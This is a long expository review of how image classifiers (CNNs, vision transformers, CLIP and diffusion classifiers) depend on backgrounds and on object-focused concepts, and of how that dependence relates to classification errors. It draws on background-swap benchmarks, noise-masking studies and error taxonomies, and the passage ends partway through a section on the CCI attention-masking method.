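# Background reliance and object-focused concepts in image classifiers, and their link to classification errors

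## Objects, backgrounds, concepts and shortcuts in image classification

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one name from a list, such as "zebra" or "digital clock". It can arrive at "zebra" from the dry grass around the animal, although users tend to assume that it relies on the animal itself. On most photographs of zebras, nobody would notice the difference. Background reliance is the extent to which a classifier's output depends on the object's surroundings when the object is in the picture. Researchers disagree about how many classification errors it explains.

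Most modern classifiers are neural networks. The network computes a class score (or logit) for each class from an image, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights on labelled photographs until the right class usually gets the highest score. Researchers then count how often the network is right on a test set of photographs that they kept out of training.

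The photographs usually come from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version that became standard, which has 1000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. The pictures come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one hand-checked label. The label applies to the whole frame and doesn't mark which pixels show the object, so any pattern anywhere in the picture that predicts the label will help the network during training. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which an algorithm also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance or its context.

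### How CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP reach a decision

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Later layers apply new filters to the maps from earlier layers, so a number deep in the network depends on a larger region of the image but still corresponds to a rough position in it. Many CNNs, including the widely used ResNet-50, then average each map over all positions and compute the class scores from these averages. In a photo of a cow on grass, responses on the grass therefore enter the average in the same way as responses on the cow.

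The vision transformer (ViT) lacks most of this built-in locality. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, called a patch token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 224² / 16² = 196 patch tokens. They put one extra vector in front, the CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the image. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token take in a weighted mixture of all the others, near or far. At the end, the network computes the class scores from the CLS token, although some ViTs have no CLS token and average the patch tokens instead. Attention can therefore give the token at a patch of grass information about a cow elsewhere in the image after a few layers.

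In both kinds of network, the last layer usually has one weight vector per class. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) treat these vectors as class prototypes. The score for "cow" is high when the network's final vector summarizing the image points in a similar direction to the cow prototype.

CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, replaces those prototypes with language. One encoder turns an image into a vector and another turns a text into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify an image, CLIP inserts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and chooses the sentence whose vector points in the direction closest to the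 image's vector. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) writes the decision as a single formula:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\ \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{\text{img}}(x)\|\,\|f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\|}$$

x is the image, y_i is the i-th class name and p(y_i) is the sentence built from that name. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. CLIP's image encoder can be either a ResNet or a ViT, so CLIP is a training method rather than a third architecture. A difference between CLIP and an ImageNet-trained ViT may come from the captions used to train CLIP.

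### Why surroundings predict labels

The foreground is the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object, and the background is every other pixel in the image. A segmentation mask, a map that marks the object's pixels, separates the two. The background can include other objects as well as scenery. In a photograph labelled "trout", for example, the angler holding the fish is part of the background.

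Backgrounds predict labels mainly because objects tend to appear in particular places, such as zebras in grasslands and sharks in water (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025, *Concept Regions Matter*). Photographers add other regularities by preferring well-lit pictures with the subject in the middle. In the best-known example of background reliance, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow", and for another seaside picture, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

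Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test with pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion rather than by a photographer. They trained a CNN on animals at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from locations it had not been trained on, though the species were largely the same. When they cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. This is consistent with the surroundings interfering with classification, though cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame. Even with cropping, the error more than doubled at new locations. Lighting, camera and viewing distance change along with the scenery, so a drop in accuracy at a new location is not enough to show which of them caused it.

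That CNN is old, but newer models are also sensitive to background. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds and tested 35 CNNs, ViTs and vision–language models. All 35 lost accuracy as the background became less related to the object.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its usual name, shortcut learning, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

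Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. All three also work on an ordinary test set, because its images come from the same source as the training images and the shapes sit in the same corners. When they moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify by location.

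A rule can fail at three points. Some rules do not fit the training images. Others fit them but fail on new images of the same kind, which is called overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of images but fails when conditions change, while the intended rule still works. High accuracy on the ImageNet test set does not show whether a classifier has learned a shortcut or the intended rule, because the test photographs come from similar sources to the training photographs and still show cows on grass.

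Networks rely on cues such as location or grass partly because the usual training objective does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works. Geirhos and colleagues also doubted that more data would solve the problem, since large datasets contain the same systematic links between objects and places.

Shortcuts are not the same as backgrounds. Grass is good evidence for a cow wherever cows stand on grass, and it becomes a shortcut only relative to conditions in which they don't. People also use context. They recognise an object faster in its expected setting, though their answers suffer much less when the setting is missing. Some shortcuts are on the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which standard networks label "elephant", possibly using only foreground pixels.

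### Heatmaps and concepts

The cat also shows the limits of heatmaps, the most common tool for explaining a classifier's output. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. Here it would highlight the cat's body, and a reader would probably conclude that the network had responded to the cat's shape. As *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) points out, a heatmap shows where a model responds but not what it responds to there, and the reader's guess can be wrong.

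Researchers are therefore interested in concepts. A concept is a direction or group of activations inside a model that responds to one recognisable visual pattern, such as striped fur, a wheel rim or rippled water. The same 2025 paper used a concept method to link certain visual patterns to the class "basketball". The researchers cut out instances of those patterns from images that the model had assigned to other classes, including "volleyball", "racket" and "wooden spoon", and combined them into one image. The model labelled the result "basketball", which would have been hard to predict from a heatmap of any one source image.

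Concepts also differ from heatmaps in scope. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) contrasts heatmaps, which each explain one decision about one image, with concepts, which belong to the model and can appear in thousands of images. The two also combine well. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a method that draws a separate heatmap for each concept to show both what the pattern is and where it occurs. Some techniques for finding concepts use directions in activation space, while others, such as *CE-FAM* (2025), use weighted mixtures of feature maps.

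Once researchers know where a concept activates in an image, they can use a segmentation mask to label it as object-focused or background. An object-focused concept activates mostly inside the object's mask, and a background concept mostly outside it. Researchers measure a concept's importance separately, by how much the model's output changes when they remove or weaken the concept. A background concept may have an importance close to zero.

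### Three claims about using the background

The claim that a model "uses the background" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a classifier might correctly label a photograph of a heron standing in reeds as "heron".

**Background information is present in the model.** A researcher trains a small extra model to predict, from the network's internal vectors for many such photographs, whether the setting is reeds, sand or tarmac. It is right almost every time. The network therefore encodes the setting, but this information might be present in every layer without affecting the score for "heron".

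**A classifier can identify a missing object's class from the background alone.** The researcher now paints out the bird and fills the gap with more reeds, and the classifier still returns "heron". The share of images on which this happens is the background-only accuracy. In tests by Bersch and colleagues, it averaged 13.3% over six representative models, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1000 classes. However, a classifier has to return some class, and the reeds are the only evidence left once the bird is removed. They may not affect the prediction when the bird is present.

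**The background changes the decision when the object is there.** This is background reliance proper, and testing it means keeping the heron and changing the reeds. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write the effect of a visual cue q on the predicted class c as

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where z_c is the score for the class and x^{\setminus q} is the same image without the cue. Say the heron in reeds scores 9.0 for "heron" and 7.5 for "crane". The researcher replaces the reeds with a car park, and the heron score drops to 8.2 while the crane score stays put. Then Δ is 0.8. The classifier did rely on the reeds, but the label survives. Had the heron score dropped to 7.1, Δ would be 1.9 and the answer would now be "crane".

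A car park background adds its own evidence, at least for cars, and cutting and pasting leaves traces around the bird. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) controls for the traces by pasting the object in both of the conditions it compares. Its measure, the BG-Gap, is the accuracy with a background from the object's own class minus the accuracy with a background from a random class.

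Their results also show that the second and third claims are distinct, because a network can classify better from the background alone and still lose less accuracy when the background is wrong. On ImageNet-9, their nine-class test set, ResNet-50 named the right class from the background alone slightly more often than the small CNN MobileNet did, 17.8% against 15.7%. Yet its BG-Gap was less than half as large, 6.0 points against 13.6.

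An image classifier can show a strong signal at background positions without relying on the background for its accuracy. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that in an ImageNet-trained ViT, the patches most strongly correlated with the CLS token lay mostly in the background. When the researchers masked the highest-scoring patches in the input image, up to 70% of them, accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose, while masking the lowest-scoring patches cut it sharply. They suggest that information about the object had spread into the background tokens during training. If so, a strong signal at a background position may reflect the object rather than the background.

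### Three views of where errors come from

Suppose a classifier labels the heron in the car park "crane". The work of Xiao and colleagues supports the view that the classifier has learned backgrounds as shortcuts. On that view, it errs because the helpful reeds are missing or because the car park is misleading. Agarwal and colleagues hold that most errors concern the object itself, such as its pose, size or likeness to another class, so this heron might well have been labelled a crane among the reeds too. Bersch and colleagues treat recognition as a competition between object and background evidence. On their account, evidence for the heron can be present in many of the network's patch tokens and still not carry through to the final decision.

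## The case that background shortcuts cause errors

On the shortcut view, a network learns to recognise fish partly by the water around them, because water predicts the label. It is then liable to miss a fish on a kitchen table, where there is no water and the table may be evidence for another class. Experiments that change the background strongly support this account, but there is much less support for it from unedited photographs.

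### Objects on swapped backgrounds

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues made a dataset called ImageNet-9 by grouping 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish). It has 5045 training images and 450 test images for each broad class. They also made seven edited versions of the dataset. For most, they cut out the object with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. For two, they covered the whole box around the object.

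The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on each version. One was trained on the original photographs and the other on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on randomised backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
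| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background with the object's silhouette in black | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Background with a black box over the object | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Background with more background tiled over the object | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs was right on 73.8% of objects with a background from their own class and 53.6% with a background from a random class, a BG-Gap of 20.2 points. Xiao and colleagues also found smaller gaps, from 6 to 14 points, in networks trained on all of ImageNet. MobileNet-v3s, for example, was right on 69.7% and 56.1%, a gap of 13.6 points. Networks trained on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points.

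The gap evidently depends heavily on the training set. ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0 points after training on ImageNet and 14.3 after training on the larger nine-class set. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but didn't find it. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it.

A background can cause an error because it lacks the usual cues or because it contains misleading ones, and the results on black backgrounds give a rough estimate of how much each contributes. The network trained on original photographs scored 73.8% with a helpful background, 63.2% with a black one and 53.6% with a random one. About half of the gap between helpful and random backgrounds therefore comes from losing the usual cues, and about half from adding misleading ones. The split is approximate because the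 network was not trained on images with black backgrounds.

The second network, which trained on images whose backgrounds did not predict the object's class, is good evidence that the first had learned a shortcut. It scored 71.5% on objects with random backgrounds, against 53.6% for the first network, so many of the objects that the first network missed were recognisable. Training on pasted images can't explain much of that difference, since the second network did slightly worse than the first on pasted objects with helpful backgrounds. The second network's BG-Gap was practically zero, but it scored 12.7 points lower than the first on the original photographs, where the usual background would have helped.

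The background-only results slightly overstate how much networks can learn from backgrounds. The box that covers an object shows the object's size, which is a clue to its class. A network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on the tiled images. Some of the 40.5% in the table probably comes from object size too.

ImageNet-9 also doesn't measure confusions within its broad classes. A network that mistakes a beagle for a basset hound is still marked correct, because both are dogs. The benchmark tests whether changing the background can make a network confuse broad classes, such as dog and fish, and these errors are rarer on ordinary photographs than the experiments might suggest.

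### The worst background, and the usual one

Xiao and colleagues then looked for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. Some backgrounds caused errors on many objects. The worst insect background made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect foregrounds as insects, and 66.55% of the non-insect foregrounds were mislabeled this way on at least one insect background.

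The 87.5% is a worst-case figure, not an error rate. An object counts towards it if just one background from a large collection causes the classifier to get it wrong, even if the classifier gets it right on all the others. Most insect backgrounds fooled the classifier far less often than the worst few. The figure matters most where someone might choose the background deliberately, or where a system will process so many scenes that a bad one is bound to turn up.

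Xiao and colleagues compared the network's predictions on three versions of each test image: the original, the object on a random background, and the background alone. They counted an image as dependent on its background if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. About 35% of images met this criterion. For some of these, the background alone was enough for a correct prediction, while for others a correct prediction required both the object and its original background.

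"Needs" is a little strong, because a random background removes the helpful scenery but also adds misleading scenery and traces of cutting and pasting. The same network's accuracy dropped from 86.0% on original photographs to 73.8% on objects pasted onto new backgrounds from the right class. Some images must therefore have failed because of the editing, or because backgrounds vary within a class, and the 35% includes them.

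Xiao and colleagues also measured how often the network made errors that are hard to attribute to anything but the background. In these cases, the network misclassified the original photograph, gave the same wrong answer for the background alone, and classified the object correctly on a random background. Such cases made up 3% of the network's predictions. The network got about 14% of the original test images wrong, so the background appears to have caused roughly a fifth of its errors, with the rest due to other causes.

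The large and small numbers are consistent. In ImageNet-9, as in ImageNet, the background usually matches the object, so a network that relies on the background usually benefits. Errors appear when the two don't match, which happens in few of the test photographs. A defender of the shortcut view can fairly reply that this is the problem with shortcuts, and that the 3% would rise where mismatches are more common, such as in a place where cows do stand on beaches.

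More accurate networks were also less affected by changes in background. Architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on every version of ImageNet-9, including the background-only ones. But accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose faster than background-only accuracy, and the BG-Gap tended to shrink. Among the networks trained on nine classes, it fell from 22.0 points for the least accurate to 13.0 for the most accurate. So proponents of the shortcut view can't assume that networks improve on benchmarks by relying more on backgrounds.

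### Birds, camera traps and X-rays

Conditions do change outside the laboratory. In the camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues, the error rate more than doubled at new locations, although the light and the camera changed along with the scenery. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) cites a medical example, a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a CNN for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network had learned to tell which hospital system an image came from, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and it did poorly on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that a CNN for detecting COVID-19 relied on text markers in the X-ray. Neither cue was part of the patient's illness, and accuracy at the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

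Sagawa and colleagues built a cleaner test called Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier must decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds in the usual training set appear over water, so images that break this pattern, such as a waterbird over land, test whether the classifier relies on the background.

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, used the 5794 Waterbirds test images to test a CLIP model they had trained themselves. They hadn't trained it on Waterbirds, so it can't have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from that dataset. The model got 80.2% of waterbirds right over water and 48.1% over land. For landbirds, it got 71.7% right over land and 38.8% over water. There were three possible answers, so 38.8% is not far above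 guessing.

Ranasinghe and colleagues tested a second model, a modified CLIP called CLIPpy, on the same images. CLIPpy summarizes an image by taking the strongest response across all patches instead of using a CLS token, and it starts from differently pre-trained encoders. It scored 76.9% on waterbirds over water and 74.9% over land, and its accuracy on landbirds fell by only 4.1 points on the wrong background. These results show that the pasted birds were visible enough to classify, and that the ordinary CLIP model got them wrong because of the background.

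The Waterbirds dataset offers strong evidence that a background can cause a classifier to mislabel a visible object. But it is about as favourable to the shortcut view as a test can be, because its two categories are defined by habitat. A lake is relevant to the label "waterbird" in a way that it isn't to "mallard". The drop in accuracy on Waterbirds therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the drop on a dataset with 1000 classes of species and household items.

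### Repainted backgrounds

Pasted objects have rough edges and often look absurd. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems by using an image generator to paint a new background around the original object. A segmentation model finds the object and protects its pixels, and a text prompt specifies what to paint everywhere else. The prompt can be the object's class name, a caption of the original picture, or a request for a colourful or textured background. They called the dataset ImageNet-B.

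Seven ImageNet-trained networks, four transformers and three CNNs, classified several versions of the same 1000 images. Their average accuracy was 97.7% on the originals, 94.7% with a background painted from the class name and 91.1% with one painted from the caption. It fell to 83.4% with the most damaging colour prompt and 81.6% with the most damaging texture prompt.

The caption result is the sensible baseline, just as a background from the right class is for the BG-Gap. The caption describes the original scene, so most of the accuracy lost with it probably comes from the repainting itself or from small differences in the scene. The textured background lowers accuracy by another 9.5 points, which is a real effect on recognisable objects but much smaller than Waterbirds would suggest. Malik and colleagues also started from pictures that an ensemble of networks mostly classified correctly,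 and dropped those without a clear boundary between object and background. Accuracy on the original pictures was therefore close to its ceiling. The test measures how often changing the background makes a correct classification wrong, but it can't explain why a network misclassified any of the original photographs.

The average accuracy of CLIP models rose from 77.4% to 81.6% when the generator painted a background from the class name, while the ImageNet-trained networks did not improve. The new backgrounds seem to have been more typical of the class than the real ones, and to have helped the models recognize some objects they had previously missed. Another possible reason, raised by Malik and colleagues, is that the generator uses CLIP's own text encoder, so its pictures may suit CLIP unusually well. With textured backgrounds, the CLIP models' average accuracy fell to 58.9%.

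Malik and colleagues also had the generator adjust the background to fool a ResNet-50. That network's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the average over all seven networks dropped to 21.7%. Like the test with the worst backgrounds in ImageNet-9, this was an attack, and photographers are unlikely to come across such backgrounds. Still, backgrounds built to fool one network often fooled the other six, so the weakness is not limited to that network.

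### Adding noise where a feature responds

All of these experiments give the object new surroundings, which also give the classifier new evidence. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) kept the original scene and added noise to parts of it to find out which visual features matter for a class, whether those features belong to the object, and how much accuracy drops when noise covers them.

They began with a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny malicious changes in the image and tends to give it features that people can interpret. The last layer before the class scores has 2048 features. To choose the ones that matter for a class i, they computed the importance of each feature j as

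$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where r̄_j(i) is the feature's average activation on images that the network assigns to class i, and w_{i,j} is the weight with which the feature enters that class's score. The product is the average amount that the feature adds to the score. For each of 232 classes they kept the five features with the highest values.

Five workers then judged each feature by looking at the five images that activated it most strongly, with heatmaps, and at versions of those images altered to amplify the feature. They voted on whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature was "core" if most of them chose the main object and "spurious" otherwise. The spurious features are all background concepts as the term is used here, because separate objects, such as the fingers around a plaster, also count as background. Of the 1160 features,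 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

The test itself uses each feature's activation map as a soft mask m, with values between 0 and 1, and adds random noise z to the image x:

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.05 where it is 0.2, and pixels where the mask is 0 don't change. A person can still easily recognise the picture. If accuracy falls, the classifier was using something in the noisy region.

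A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of images in the class "drake" (a male duck). Adding noise to any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any of the core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This suggests that the network recognised drakes mainly by the water around them, which its test accuracy alone would not have revealed.

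Drakes were an extreme case, but not the only one. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, Singla and Feizi found a spurious feature whose loss lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than the loss of some core feature. They also tested four standard CNNs (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7) on all classes. In each, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on core regions at every noise level. They concluded that the networks made no real distinction between the object and its surroundings.

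That conclusion did not hold up well when two of the same researchers and a colleague extended the work to all 1000 classes. Singla and colleagues noticed that the earlier comparison had used different images for core and spurious features, and that the spurious masks often covered part of the object. Some of the apparent harm from adding noise to the background was presumably due to noise on the object. They therefore enlarged the core masks to cover more of the object and treated everything outside them as spurious.

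With the new masks, ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points from noise outside the object's core regions and 34.6 points from noise on them. All 42 networks tested lost more from noise on the core regions, often several times as much. A few CNNs gained slightly when noise covered the rest of the picture. The drake result may well be right about drakes, but the general claim that networks treat object and background alike seems to have depended heavily on the earlier masks.

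What remained were differences between networks. A raw drop in accuracy is a poor way to compare them, because some networks tolerate noise of any kind. Singla and colleagues therefore used a measure they call relative core sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}$$

Here a_C is the accuracy with noise outside the core regions, a_S is the accuracy with noise inside them, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest possible difference between a_C and a_S for a network with that average, so a high value means the network depends mostly on the object. For ResNet-50, a_C was 84.5% and a_S was 57.6%, which gives 26.9 / 57.9 = 0.46. CNNs averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, and CLIP models with a ViT encoder had the lowest values.

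### Which features were active in the errors

Singla and colleagues also studied errors on images without added noise. For each class, they compared the images that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly assigned to that class with those it wrongly assigned to it. If background shortcuts cause errors, the wrongly assigned images should activate the class's spurious features strongly and its core features weakly.

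In one example, the network labelled a fireboat "airship". The core features for airships were much weaker than in real pictures of airships, but a spurious feature that seems to respond to cloudy sky was strong. In another example, a spurious feature helped the network. Most of the stick in a picture of a burning match lies outside the frame, but the network still gave the right answer because of the flame, which the workers had not counted as part of a matchstick.

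Of the 324 classes that had both kinds of feature, 84 followed the airship pattern, with spurious features stronger and core features weaker in the wrongly assigned images. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped to distinguish images that belonged to the class from those that didn't. Among these 101 classes, spurious features did harm about five times as often as they helped. Each of these features contributes directly to the class score, so a stronger spurious feature pushes the network towards the wrong class.

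The other 223 classes are a problem for explaining most errors this way. In those classes, both kinds of feature moved in the same direction, so the comparison doesn't single out the background as the cause. The averages also don't show how many individual errors fit each pattern. The analysis, from 2022, covers only one adversarially trained CNN, which is a somewhat unusual kind of network.

### Diffusion classifiers

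Newer evidence comes from a different kind of model. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text. Researchers have found that it can also classify. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested a classifier built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. It adds noise to the image, asks the model to predict that noise once for every class name, and picks the name that leads to the smallest error:

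$$\hat{y} = \underset{k}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\Theta(z_t, t, c_k)\|^2 \right]$$

ε is the noise that was added, z_t is a compressed version of the image after the addition of noise at level t, c_k is the text for class k, and ε_Θ is the model's prediction of the noise. The weights w_t set how much each noise level counts. The squared error adds up over the whole image, so a large background makes up a large part of the sum.

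Fathi and colleagues used 20 classes from ImageNet-B, with 525 images per background type. For comparison, they ran OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an openly available CLIP model with the same text encoder.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Painted from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Painted from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
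| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 14.7 points with altered colours and 19.0 with altered textures, against 5.5 and 7.4 for OpenCLIP. Removing the background altogether gives stronger evidence, because the diffusion classifier lost about 10 points with the object still in full view, while OpenCLIP lost almost none. Fathi and colleagues also found more error on the background than on the object at every noise level. The ratio of object error to background error was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with ordinary backgrounds and 0.25 to 0.35 with altered colours and textures.

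This ratio is meant to explain the classifier's dependence on the background, but it is not quite enough on its own. The classifier picks the class with the lowest total error, so only differences between classes matter. Suppose the text "fish" gives an error of 20 on the object and 80 on the background, and "bird" gives 30 and 80. The background makes up most of both totals, but it adds the same amount to each, so "fish" wins with 100 against 110 because of the object. If "bird" fitted the background better and its error there were 65, "bird" would win with 95 against 100. A large background error makes it possible for the background to change the predicted class in this way, but doesn't prove that it does. The accuracy figures are better evidence that this happens.

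Little of this applies to ordinary classifiers. Instead of adding up errors over pixels, a CNN or a ViT learns weights for its features, so it can give a background feature a weight near zero however much of the picture the background fills. OpenCLIP used the same text encoder as the diffusion classifier and was given the same images, but it lost less than half as much accuracy, so the diffusion classifier's larger loss probably comes from its scoring rule or image model. Fathi and colleagues found the same tendency in Stable Diffusion 3, where a textured background cut accuracy from 42.1% to 26.7%, but this is weak support because the classifier already failed on most of the original images.

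For CNNs, ViTs and CLIP, the more useful numbers in the study are OpenCLIP's own losses of 5.5 and 7.4 points. Bersch and colleagues also found losses in their 35 models.

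## The case that most errors concern the object itself

Most test photographs show the object in an ordinary setting, yet classifiers still get some of them wrong. An alternative to the shortcut view is that the model usually responds to the object in these photographs but misclassifies it. If so, a model that used no background information would still make most of the same mistakes.

### What people see in the mistakes

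*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined the mistakes of ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters that was among the most accurate ImageNet models of its day. The model had made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 photographs for which earlier researchers had tried to record every correct label instead of only one. A panel of five reviewed each mistake and decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was correct or arguable, or because the official label was at fault. Some cases required research. To confirm that a plain yellow car was a taxi, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched for pictures of that city's taxis.

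The panel sorted the 378 real mistakes into four types. In a fine-grained error, the model confuses two similar classes, such as a wall clock and a sundial. An out-of-vocabulary error is similar, but the object belongs to no ImageNet class, as when ViT-3B called a chinchilla a hamster. In a non-prototypical error, the object is an unusual example of its class. The fourth type is spurious correlation, as when the model labelled a desk with a mouse and a monitor "desktop computer", although no computer was in view.

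Spurious correlations made up 13.8% of the mistakes, and the first two types together made up 78.3%. A second model, Greedy Soups, made 249 mistakes, and the panel attributed 12.9% of them to spurious correlations. These figures may overstate the role of shortcuts, because the panel also used the category for wrong answers that looked nothing like the true class, whether or not anything in the surroundings explained them.

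Some spurious errors seem to come from the training photographs. ViT-3B labelled a picture of a hammer standing upright outdoors as "shovel". Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training images whose vectors were closest to that picture's, and all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. But the upright position belongs to the object and the outdoor setting to the background, so this example doesn't show which of them caused the error.

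### Sorting the mistakes automatically

Because reviewing errors by hand is slow, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the sorting and ran it on 962 models. For each error, the program tries the possible explanations in order of severity and stops at the first that fits. The researchers drew up 161 groups of similar classes by hand, and an error is fine-grained if the predicted and true classes belong to the same group. The program checks last for spurious correlations, where the wrongly predicted class often appears in photographs together with something that is in the picture. For instance, one model answered "ski" for a picture of a person in a ski mask in front of the Alps, with no skis visible.

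The table compares the program with the expert panel on the 378 mistakes of ViT-3B.

| Type of error | Expert panel | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 224 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 54 | 49 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 |
| Unexplained | – | 62 |

The program attributes 31 of the 378 mistakes (8.2%) to spurious correlations, and the panel attributes 52 (13.8%). Both shares are small, but only seven mistakes are in both groups. Random selections of 31 and 52 mistakes would have about four in common (52 × 31 / 378 = 4.3), so the two figures do little to confirm each other. Of the 52 mistakes that the panel blamed on spurious correlations, the program counted 22 as one of the two fine-grained types and left 23 unexplained.

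The program is also likely to miss many background effects, because it detects only cues that are themselves ImageNet classes, which it finds from 1019 pairs of classes that occur together in photographs with several labels. It would miss plain grass or an unusual colour of light, for example. Peychev and colleagues also left out errors that happen because a helpful cue is missing. This is a large omission, since losing the usual cues accounted for about half of the gap between helpful and random backgrounds in the ImageNet-9 experiments.

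Fine-grained confusions explained up to 88% of a model's errors on living things and up to 50% of its errors on manufactured objects. For manufactured objects, the share of errors due to spurious correlations grew as models became more accurate, and reached 15% in the best ones. The view that errors concern the object is therefore stronger for species, where ImageNet has many near-identical classes, than for household items, which people often photograph among other things.

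A deeper limitation of both taxonomies is that they compare the wrong label with the contents of the image without examining what the model relied on. If a model labels a jaguar as a cheetah, the error counts as fine-grained, even if the model would have labeled it correctly without the open grassland in the background.

### Tracing an error to a region of the image

Agarwal and colleagues tried to close this gap by locating the evidence for each wrong answer in the image. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), works on CLIP models with a ViT encoder. It first groups an image's patch tokens into seven clusters of similar vectors. For the heron in the reeds, one cluster might cover the bird, another the reeds and another the sky.

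CCI then hides the clusters one at a time. In a ViT, an attention score A(i, j) determines how much token i takes in from patch j. To hide cluster C_k, CCI changes the scores to

$$\hat{A}_k(i,j) = \begin{cases} A(i,j), & j \notin C_k \\ -\infty, & j \in C_k \end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so the CLS token receives no information directly from the patches in that cluster. The image stays intact, which avoids the artificial edges that painting over a region would create.

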